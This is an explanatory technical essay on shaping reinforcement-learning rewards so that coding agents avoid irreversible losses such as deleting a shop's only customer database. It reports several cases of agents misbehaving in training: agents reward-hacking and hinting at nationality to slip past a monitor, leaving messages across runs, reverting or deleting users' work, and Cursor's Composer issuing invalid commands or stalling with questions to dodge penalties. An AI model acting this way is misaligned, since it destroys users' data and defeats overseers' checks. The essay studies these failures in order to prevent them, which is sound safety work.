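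In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants. It almost never triggered the monitor that penalized mentions of nationality. When the researchers switched the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the score of the model trained with MONA barely changed.

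The third was a grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that the original researchers released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Scored once, as intended |
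|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath also replaced the ideal approval with predictions from a trained classifier. The best such run had no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Those runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low rate probably reflects too little training. They also provide little evidence about whether a learned overseer would keep preventing reward hacking over longer training.

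The rule against basing approval on outcomes matters because an overseer who waits for the actual result and rewards each action accordingly would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of a loan summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model then made, the agent again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to foresee that strategy's value. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA.

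### Whether approval can carry the cost of a deletion

A short horizon alone would strengthen the incentive to delete the database in the disk task. Deleting it ends the task at once for a reward of 0.99, while the first command of the careful route earns −0.01. Krueger and colleagues make the related point that removing an agent's incentive to change something does not give the agent an incentive to preserve it.

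Approval has to make up the difference. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the later reward that the best policy would earn, MONA finds the best policy for the original reward. In the disk task, that policy deletes the database. After its first command, the careful route still has 0.96 to come, so the comparison is

checking first: −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95

deletion: 0.99 + 0 = 0.99

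The overseer must therefore also subtract more than 0.04 for the loss that the shop would suffer after the episode. A penalty in the verifier would have to exceed the same threshold, but the overseer can penalize the command itself, without waiting for a customer report to fail. Approval can represent an irreversible loss without lengthening the incentivized episode, as long as the overseer recognizes the loss.

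That condition is hard to meet because the overseer has to know that customers.db is the only copy when the agent issues the command, and the agent gains by describing it as a spare. The loss can also happen over several steps. An agent might move the database to a temporary folder, which is reversible, and empty the folder ten commands later. An overseer who judged the second command without knowing about the first would approve it. A single command can also run a script that deletes thousands of files. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

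MONA also doesn't rule out long-term goals. Carlsmith doesn't count an overseer's predictions as part of the incentivized episode, but warns that rewarding a model for the long-term effects an overseer predicts might teach it to pursue such effects. The predictions may also be too vague to distinguish between, for example, the goal of keeping the shop's records safe and the goal of keeping control of them. A designer can reduce this risk for irreversible actions by disapproving of specific losses and giving no approval for influence over later tasks.

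### One long episode or several linked ones

A designer who does want later rewards to count can run one long episode or link several short ones. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give a formula for the second option. The return for an action at turn t of episode n is

G(n, t) = g(n, t) + Σ κᵐ⁻ⁿ g(m, 0), summed over the later episodes m

where g(n, t) is the discounted reward from turn t to the end of episode n, g(m, 0) is the whole return of a later episode, and κ is a discount factor between episodes.

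If the files and the agent's memory carry over and both κ and the ordinary discount factor γ are 1, this return equals that of one long episode. With lower values the two differ, because a long episode discounts a later reward by the number of turns since the action, while the linked version applies the same κ to the next episode whether the agent acted early or late in the current one. Jiang and colleagues use κ = 0.6 and three episodes. With γ = 1, caution would then give the higher return if the probability of a report worth 1 in the next episode exceeded 0.04 / 0.6, or about 7%. For a report two episodes ahead, the threshold would be about 11%.

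Their own experiments don't have this effect, because every episode restarts from the same state and only the agent's memory of earlier attempts carries over. The training is meant to teach the agent to explore. In Minesweeper, a test game, an agent that clicks on a mine loses, but it can use what it learned in its next attempt on the same board. Success rates were 14 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning in Minesweeper, and 19 points higher in a simulated web shop. Combining resets with memory is wrong for a designer worried about deletion, because an agent could delete a file to see whether anything needed it, and training would reward the discovery while the reset restored the file.

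The incentive depends on whether the state and the credit both carry over:

| Files carry over | Credit carries over | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Later losses count against it, as in one long episode |
| Yes | No | Later episodes suffer, but the deletion costs nothing |
| No | Yes | The file returns, and the agent may gain by experimenting |
| No | No | The file returns, and the deletion costs nothing |

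Even when no return spans two episodes, an action can get credit for rewards in later episodes if the learner adds an estimated value for the last state, as Pardo and colleagues do at time limits. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a paper on simulated robots, lists this among the choices that researchers often leave undocumented. If the next episode starts from that state and the estimates are accurate, cutting a long episode into short ones leaves the incentive unchanged. A designer who shortens episodes to limit an agent's horizon should therefore check whether the learner adds these estimates.

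In one long episode, the agent can look back at the command that removed the database, and perhaps admit the mistake or search for a backup, but if the transcript is cleared between episodes, it finds only a missing file. Keeping every transcript soon becomes impractical. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) reports experiments on consecutive episodes that had to stay short because the model could process only about 32,000 tokens.

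### State that persists by accident

Episodes that a designer believes are separate may share a cache, a log or some other service outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were meant to be isolated from one another but left messages that persisted across separate runs.

If each return counts only rewards from its own episode, an agent gets no reward for leaving a message that helps a later run. But a later agent that finds the message may score higher because of it, so training can reinforce searching for what earlier runs left behind. If the developer also keeps whichever version of the model performs best over many runs, a version that leaves and reads messages has an advantage. State that accidentally survives the reset can therefore give agents a reason to influence later episodes, but it gives them no reason to protect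 the shop's database, which the reset still restores.

Comparing each new sandbox with a recorded baseline, as Amazon's service does for grading, would reveal files left in the sandbox but not data left in a shared service. The designer also has to reset or isolate any shared services. To test whether this worked, the designer can have one run write a harmless marker everywhere it has access, then check whether any later run can read it.

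## Simulated users and systems that react within the episode

Linking episodes makes a loss affect the agent's return, but it also gives the agent an incentive to influence its later tasks. A designer can instead keep episodes separate and make the consequences of a deletion occur in the same episode. On a real computer, someone might notice the loss of customers.db when the developer looks for the file or when customers can't log in. A sandbox can simulate these events before the verifier runs, so that they affect that episode's return.

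### Four reactions to a missing database

Suppose the sandbox also runs a copy of the shop's website, which reads customers.db whenever a customer logs in. The deletion could then set off any of these reactions:

| Reaction | Trigger | What the agent observes | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated user notices | The user opens the project folder and finds no database | A message asking where the file went | The verifier subtracts a penalty |
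| A service fails | The login page tries to read the missing file | Errors in the log or on the page | Login tests fail at the end |
| An alert fires | A monitor counts the customer records and finds none | A warning in the output of the next command | None, unless the designer adds one |
| The episode ends | A program outside the sandbox detects the deletion | Nothing further | The agent forfeits any reward still to come |

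Responding to a mistake with a message, an error or a warning, rather than ending the episode, gives the agent time to search for a backup or admit the mistake. A simulated website also has to work reliably when the agent leaves it alone, because random crashes would lower the reward of careful attempts too.

### What the agent observes and what it never sees

The agent bases each action on the history hₜ, which usually doesn't include the reward. The designer therefore has to decide separately whether a reaction appears in the history and whether it changes the reward.

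A warning that doesn't change the reward can teach the agent to ignore warnings. Suppose the shop keeps a backup on another machine, and the agent needs ten commands to find it, make room on the disk and restore the records. With the usual cost of 0.01 per command, the returns are:

| Behaviour | Warning only | Warning, plus a penalty of 0.5 if the records are missing at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Checks first and keeps the database | 0.95 | 0.95 |
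| Deletes it, then restores the backup | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Deletes it and ignores the warning | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The penalty ranks the three behaviours correctly. Without a warning, the same penalty would still discourage the deletion, but the agent would get little practice at repairing the damage because it would often be unaware of it.

If the repair is too easy, the agent can get a higher return by deleting first and checking later. When restoration takes only three commands, deleting first returns 0.96 and checking first returns 0.95. The verifier should then keep part of the penalty, here more than 0.01, even after a successful repair. If no backup exists, the agent can only tell the developer, and the verifier can reduce the penalty if the report is honest. The reduced penalty must still exceed the 0.04 that the agent saved by not checking.

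If the penalty applies only when the simulated user notices the loss, the agent has a reason to hide it, for instance by creating an empty file called customers.db. The penalty must also be large enough to compensate for losses the user misses. If the user notices a fraction n of deletions and the penalty is λ, checking has the higher expected return when nλ > 0.04. If the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, n must also exceed about 25% in a group of eight episodes split evenly between checking and not checking, however large λ is.

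The designer can have a program outside the sandbox inspect the files and set the penalty, while the simulated user only writes the message. The agent then can't raise its reward by reassuring the user or by switching off a monitor inside the sandbox.

### OpenAI's simulated user

OpenAI has trained its coding models with a simulated user since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a rollout. It notes that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous operations like `git clean -xfd`, which deletes untracked files, and `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes to tracked files.

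During reinforcement learning, a "user model" made edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent received positive reinforcement if it did not revert those edits during the rollout.

At the shop, the agent might be rewriting the checkout page when the developer changes the tax rate in the same file. The agent's next test fails, and the file contains a line that the agent didn't write. Running `git reset --hard` would restore the last commit but erase the developer's line. Nobody has committed that line, so the loss is irreversible within the episode. A verifier that tested only the checkout page might miss the loss, but the training system can check whether the lines written by the user model are still there.

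The agent can observe the edit but not the reward for preserving it. The system card doesn't give the size of that reward, which has to exceed whatever the agent gains by reverting. If passing the tests earns 1 and reverting raises the chance of passing from 60% to 80%, the reward for keeping the edit must be more than 0.2.

The method protects edits that the user model makes during the rollout. The customer database already existed when the rollout began, so an agent trained this way would protect it only if what it learned about new edits carried over to older files.

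OpenAI used the same training for its next two Codex models, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). With GPT-5.3-Codex, the company also added instructions to the command-line program developers use to run the model, for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding.

### From avoiding damage to undoing only its own work

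To measure the effect, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66 and GPT-5.1-Codex scored 0.70. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model for which OpenAI described the new training, scored 0.75. Since the score had already risen by 0.04 between the previous two models, this rise of 0.05 is weak evidence that the training helped. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88.

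GPT-5.3-Codex had learned to leave a user's edits alone in one kind of situation, but in a harder test that required undoing work, it usually failed to preserve the user's work. An agent often has to undo its own work in a folder that the user has also changed, so it needs to know which changes are its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports two scores for such tasks after long rollouts, "perfect reversion" and "user work preserved". GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.01 and 0.08.

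OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to revert its own changes after long rollouts while protecting simulated user work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same training for the next model. The table combines scores from the system cards. Its last column shows how often a model both avoided overwriting data and solved the task.

| Model | Date | Avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved | Avoidance and correct solution |
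|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 0.75 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Dec 2025 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Mar 2026 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 0.90, later 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | 0.83 | – | – | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Jul 2026 | 0.81 | – | – | 0.37 |
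| GPT-5.6 Luna | Jul 2026 | 0.73 | – | – | 0.32 |

Even GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work only a little more than half the time on the harder test. OpenAI also found signs of this weakness outside the test, when it cut off recordings of its staff's coding sessions partway and had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each continue from the same point. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did. Nearly all of the misbehaviour in the comparison was low in severity.

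### Avoidance with and without a correct solution

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts urging caution. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without such prompts, while also making the model more autonomous. The test for this places user changes and data in the way of a task, and the model has to finish without overwriting them.

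GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in its family, avoided overwriting data 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Both models scored 44% when the solution also had to be correct. If both measures cover the same attempts, Sol left the data alone but failed the task in 39% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 44%.

Avoidance alone is a poor measure of useful caution because an agent that did nothing would score 1. That agent would score 0 on the combined measure. Sol did as well as GPT-5.5 on the combined measure, but a harmless failure lowers that score as much as a destroyed file does, so the score doesn't reflect the rise in overwriting from 12% to 17%. A designer who cares about irreversible losses needs both measures.

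The lower avoidance score has several possible explanations. The new model was tested without the cautionary prompts, and the card doesn't state whether GPT-5.5 had them in this comparison. OpenAI also reports from separate tests that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) recounts that users reported real deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol soon after its release. OpenAI found the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, significantly less likely to take destructive actions.

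### When the user's edit is wrong

OpenAI's reward assumes that the agent should keep whatever the user changed, but users also make mistakes. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the agent must override the user's edit to complete its task. They also analyzed a collection of real coding sessions and found that users had changed the code in 59% of them.

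Their benchmark adds a mistaken user to existing programming tasks in four steps:

1. Three models attempt each task, and the system records which lines they read and change. Lines that the attempts have in common are probably important to the solution.
2. A separate agent, based on GPT-5.5, writes a small and plausible but wrong edit near those lines. The edits average seven changed lines.
3. The system validates the edit by running the task's tests. They must fail with the edit alone, pass with the reference solution alone, and fail when the system applies the edit and then the reference solution.
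4. When the tested agent reads or changes the affected lines, the system applies the edit and sends a message from the simulated user. It can do this up to three times per task.

Validation ensures that the edit doesn't solve the task and doesn't go away when the agent adds a correct solution on top of it. It doesn't always show that the edit and the solution conflict in what the code does. For 42 of the 192 edits, combining the two failed because the reference solution no longer fit the altered file.

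Another language model, GPT-4o, writes only the messages. Its instructions describe a user who sincerely believes the mistaken edit is correct. The first message is friendly, the second is firmer, and in the third the user insists that the agent stop reverting the change.

Tan and colleagues ran nine models three times on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports from real software projects. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

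| Model | Working alone | With conflicting edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 |

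The average loss was 7.7 points. Models that performed about equally well alone could differ widely once a user interfered, as Qwen 3.7 Max and MiniMax M2.7 did. GPT-5.5's small loss calls for some caution, because GPT-5.5 also wrote the edits and was one of the three models that selected the important lines.

Interruption alone doesn't explain the losses. Seven of the models lost an average of only 0.1 points when the simulated user made a small helpful edit, compared with 7.2 points when it made conflicting edits. The two conditions weren't perfectly matched, since the user made one helpful edit but up to three conflicting ones.

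Telling the agent about the edit didn't reliably help either. In single runs with four models, a message without an edit changed the success rate by between −2 and +3 points, while a silent edit lowered it by 1 to 9.5 points. Compared with the silent edit, an edit with a message raised GLM 5.1's success rate but slightly lowered the other three models' rates. This bears on the choice between observations and rewards, because an agent can receive a clear notice and still fail to respond to it effectively.

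Results were similar on longer tasks from two harder benchmarks. The average loss was 4.9 points on 25 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 3.4 points on 25 DeepSWE tasks. In these tests, the edits arrived after 25%, 50% and 75% of the number of commands that the same model had used alone. A fixed schedule is fair for testing, but in training an agent could learn when to expect the user.

### Overriding an edit without destroying it

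Tan and colleagues examined 526 runs that failed with conflicting edits on tasks that the same model usually solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's mistaken code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the model replaced it with other incorrect code, and in 11.6% it corrected only part of the affected code. MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the mistake in more than 70% of their failures, while Claude Opus 4.8 kept it in 17.2% and more often wrote a faulty replacement. Across the nine models, those that changed or removed the edit more often in these failed runs tended to lose less overall.

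Of the ten runs examined closely for each model, GPT-5.5 worked against the user's last edit in nine. OpenAI had trained this model to protect user work, which evidently did not make it defer to every edit. But an agent that scores well here also disregards a user who has explicitly told it to stop reverting the change. On a real project, the user might have a reason that the tests don't capture.

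The benchmark also doesn't distinguish between overriding the user's work and destroying it. Claude Opus 4.8 typically removed the edit with `git stash` or `git checkout`. The first command saves the user's version so that anyone can bring it back. The second, used this way, discards uncommitted changes for good. Because the tests look only at the final code, both count the same:

| Treatment of a mistaken edit | Earns OpenAI's reward for not reverting | Can pass the SWE-Touch tests | User can recover the edit |
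|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it in place | Yes | No | Yes |
| Save a copy, then replace it | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Discard it and replace it | No | Yes | No |

A designer who wants the result in the middle row could require that the tests pass, that the user's version still exists somewhere, and that the agent tells the user where. This reward would let the agent disagree with the user but penalize it for irreversibly losing the user's work. The simulated user should also be right in some episodes and wrong in others, because an agent that met only mistaken edits could learn to undo anything a user changes. Tan and colleagues recommend training on helpful, incomplete, ambiguous and conflicting edits, so that agents don't automatically accept or revert every change.

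### When ending the episode rewards the disaster

Ending the episode as soon as the agent destroys something can be a simple deterrent, because the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned. This works in the disk task, where deleting customers.db returns −0.01 if the episode ends with no reward for the build, compared with 0.95 for checking first.

The result can be the opposite on a long and difficult task. If each remaining step costs 0.01 and 50 remain, ending the episode saves the agent 0.5. Suppose that finishing the task would take all 50 steps and would then earn a reward of 1 with probability p. Continuing is worth p − 0.5 on average, so when p is below 50%, the agent does better by ending the episode. If deleting the database is the way to end it, training rewards the deletion. Leaving out the cost of the deleting command itself, the values are:

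| Chance of success | Continue | Delete the database, no penalty | Delete the database, penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.40 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 30% | −0.20 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0% | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

The designer can remove this incentive by penalizing the agent for all the steps it avoids, as the penalty of 0.5 does. Deleting then never scores better than continuing, though the two score the same when success is impossible. An additional penalty for the loss itself makes deleting score worse in that case too.

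A smaller step cost doesn't solve the problem if the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight attempts delete the database and the other four use up all their steps without success, deletion has an advantage of +1 whether each step costs 0.01 or 0.0001.

The incentive also depends on whether the agent can end the episode another way. If it can give up at any time for a reward of 0, it gains nothing further by destroying the database. An agent lacks that option if it must continue until it succeeds or runs out of steps, or if giving up carries a large penalty. Where steps earn reward, as for a simulated robot that gets points for staying upright, ending the episode early loses the reward from the remaining steps, which does deter the disaster.

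The learner must also treat this ending as final. If it added an estimate of later rewards, as Pardo and colleagues do at time limits, it would credit the deletion with rewards the agent never earned.

An agent has already learned to avoid negative rewards in a similar way. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model partly on the reactions of real users. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. Discarded examples can't reinforce anything, so presumably the updates made ordinary failures less probable, which shifted some probability to invalid commands. Cursor solved the problem by counting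 invalid commands as negative examples.

### Questions in place of edits

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on responses from real users because it considers users the hardest part of a coding environment to simulate. A simulated user always differs somewhat from real people, and an agent can learn to suit the simulation. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version of Composer, converts them into rewards and updates the weights, a cycle that takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, Composer's edits stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

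Real users also can't be reset. If Composer deletes a file that has no backup, the file stays deleted, and an angry reply can lower the reward. But Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a loss the user discovers a month later would probably not affect the reward.

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and a bad edit could bring a penalty. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it "wouldn't get punished for code it didn't write". Some of those questions were presumably useful, and Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward function never gave Composer a reason to stop asking. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

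Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. If the user would keep an edit 40% of the time, the expected reward for editing is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the agent does better by asking. If the episode ends with the question, the agent never has to use the answer, so it can ask about every difficult task.

A simulated user can correct this by answering within the episode, after which the agent still has to finish the work. Let a question cost 0.02, and let deleting a file that the developer needs cost λ. If the agent thinks the developer needs the file with probability h, and the answer is always correct, asking is worthwhile when

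hλ > 0.02

With λ = 1, the agent should ask about any file that has more than a 2% chance of being needed. It would ask about customers.db but delete an ordinary build cache without asking. Raising λ makes it ask about more files, and raising the penalty for asking makes it ask about fewer.

The simulated developer can answer correctly only if the designer has told it which files matter. It should sometimes reply that a file is safe to delete, because an agent that is always told to keep the file has no reason to ask and could learn to leave every file where it is.

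## Penalties computed from what can no longer be undone

A simulated user or a failing website reveals that a file is missing only if something needs it before the episode ends. A designer can instead subtract the loss from the reward directly. The verifier then has to determine from the sandbox what the agent destroyed and how much of it the agent could still recover.

### Comparing the disk before and after

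The simplest method takes one snapshot before the agent starts and another when it stops. The verifier lists the differences, removes those the task allows and charges for the rest:

reward = task reward − λ × (number of changes the task didn't allow)

Here are two attempts at the disk task. In the second, the agent also saved its list of large files in notes.txt.

| Path | At the start | After deleting the database | After checking first | Allowed to change |
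|---|---|---|---|---|
| cache/ | 4 GB | 4 GB | Gone | Yes |
| logs/ | 3 GB | 3 GB | Gone | Yes |
| build/shop | – | New | New | Yes |
| customers.db | 12 GB | Gone | 12 GB | No |
| tmp/build.lock | – | New | New | No |
| orders.csv | 210 rows | 214 rows | 214 rows | No |
| notes.txt | – | – | New | No |

Each attempt has three changes that the task didn't allow. With a penalty of λ = 0.05 per change, deletion returns 0.99 − 0.15 = 0.84 and checking first returns 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. Both returns fall by the same amount, so deletion still scores higher. The build program created the lock file, customers placed the four new orders, and the notes did no harm.

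Penalizing the agent only for existing data that it removed or overwrote fixes this example. Deletion then returns 0.94 and checking first returns 0.95. However, the narrower rule also does not penalize harmful additions, such as a new account with administrator rights. To keep the broad rule, the designer can run a second copy of the sandbox in which the agent does nothing, and subtract any changes that also occur there. This removes the new orders from the penalty if the simulated customers place the same orders in both copies. Running a reference solution in a third copy shows which temporary files the build normally leaves.

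The comparison has to cover the system's full state. In the main task of *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models made 20 damaging changes to office records. In 18 of them, the agent left the status field alone and altered something else, such as a description or an implementation plan. The benchmark's verifier counted all 18 as successes, and only a comparison of the full state revealed the damage.

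*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) uses a careful version of the method for testing rather than training. The researchers planted marked records in several kinds of database and compared each database before and after the agent worked. They first checked the comparison by injecting known damage. Their main measure counts a marked record as lost only if the task didn't warrant the loss and the database's own recovery procedure couldn't restore the record.

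### What the disk doesn't record

That recovery step is needed because the plain comparison doesn't show whether a missing file survives in a backup. The reverse error, overlooking a real loss, is harder to catch. If the agent deletes the shop's only backup on another machine and leaves customers.db alone, a comparison of the project folder doesn't detect the loss.

A penalty computed only from what the agent left on the disk also misses sent messages. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) treats a sent email as impossible to take back. The sender's mailbox has lost nothing, but other people have already seen the contents. The same applies to a payment or a call to an outside service. To penalize these actions, the verifier has to examine what the agent did as well as what it left on the disk.

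*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. It defines collateral damage as

CD = W \ (A ∪ B)

where W is the set of changes the agent successfully made, including messages sent, A is the set that the user authorized, and B is a small set of bookkeeping changes. The backslash means "everything in W that is not in the other two". Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change, and so did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these came from ambiguous requests, where the agent was supposed to ask before acting. Without those tasks, the second figure falls to 4.1%. The measure treats all unauthorized changes alike, whether or not they did any harm, and someone has to write the authorized set for every kind of task.

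The verifier must also take the second snapshot before anything resets the sandbox. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose reward code resets the database to replay the reference solution and then doesn't restore the agent's version. A program that read the database afterwards would grade the reference solution instead of the agent's work. An agent that only said goodbye passed the database check this way.

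### Relative reachability

Listing allowed changes for every task takes work, and a list made in advance will miss some losses. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replace the list with a general measure of which states the agent can still reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y and the maximum is over all policies. If the agent can't get to y, R is 0. With γ = 1, R is simply the best available probability of ever reaching y. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, which represents what the agent's surroundings would otherwise be like:

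d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 ), summed over all states y

|S| is the number of states. The agent receives r − β·d, where r is the task reward and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the shop's computer has only three states: database and logs both present, database only, and neither. The agent can delete the logs alone or wipe both with one command, and it can't restore anything. The baseline is the first state, and γ = 1. The table also shows a cruder penalty, which is 1 whenever the agent can't return to the baseline.

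| Final state | States still reachable | Cruder penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database and logs | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Database only | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

If the return before the penalty is 0.95 for the careful route and 0.99 for wiping both, the cruder penalty never changes which is better, because it subtracts the same amount from each return. With relative reachability, the careful route's penalty is smaller by β/3. This must exceed the 0.04 difference in return for the careful route to be better, so β must be above 0.12. It must also be below 2.85, or the agent does better by leaving the disk full, which has a return of 0.

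When there are many files, the measure barely penalizes later deletions. With n files that the agent can only keep or delete, there are 2ⁿ states, and each deletion halves the number still reachable. The first deletion therefore adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second 1/4 and the eleventh about 0.0005, whichever files they are. An agent that has already deleted ten old logs incurs almost no further penalty for deleting the customer database. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. The designer could then give more weight to states that include the database, but setting the weights requires some of the work the measure was meant to avoid.

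### Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines which changes the agent has to answer for. Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices.

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but using it penalizes the agent for changes made by people and other programs. As with rewards for future tasks, the agent then scores higher if it stops the nightly job that erases closed accounts.

The future-task method uses an inaction baseline, in which the agent has been idle since the start. This removes the agent's reason to interfere but can create a reason to undo good work. Suppose a faulty script is about to delete customers.db and the agent earns its reward by stopping the script. In the baseline, the database is gone, so saving it moves the agent away from the baseline. The agent can avoid further penalties by deleting the database after collecting the reward. This behavior is called offsetting.

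A stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. It penalizes each change only once, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by undoing the change later. But it misses delayed damage, such as a vase broken by wind from a door the agent opened, or a deletion the agent schedules for midnight. To catch this damage, the designer can run both versions forward, one where the agent acted and one where it did nothing, with the agent idle in each, and compare the results. In a sandbox, this can be done by copying the container and advancing its clock.

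Doing nothing can itself be disastrous. In the paper's example, a driver on a winding road who does nothing crashes, so a penalty measured against inaction wouldn't count coffee spilled in the car. The choice of baseline can also be manipulated. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes pricing side effects as an insurer would, fixes the do-nothing action in a contract so that the operator can't later pick whichever baseline gives the smallest charge.

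Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in three grids with 20 random seeds each: Sushi, Box and Vase. Sushi has a dish on a conveyor belt, and Box has a box that can end up in a corner. Both grids also appear in their 2020 paper on future tasks. In this paper's version of Vase, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it breaks, and offsets this by putting the vase back on the belt. The table shows which penalties led to the desired behaviour.

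| Penalty | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruder penalty, discounted | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without discounting, relative reachability also passed Vase with the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty and had nothing to offset.

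These results probably overstate how well the method works. For each penalty and grid, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden performance score, which accounts for side effects. A designer who could compute that score in a real sandbox could use it as the reward instead of adding a penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what the agent could still achieve instead of which states it could reach. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things someone might want done. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect after taking action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent receives

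R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Dividing the penalty by what the agent could achieve by doing nothing at that step makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant.

Suppose the shop has three auxiliary tasks, and deleting the database changes their values like this:

| Auxiliary task | Value after doing nothing | Value after deleting the database | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
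| Answering customer questions | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sending the newsletter | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Rebuilding the website | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

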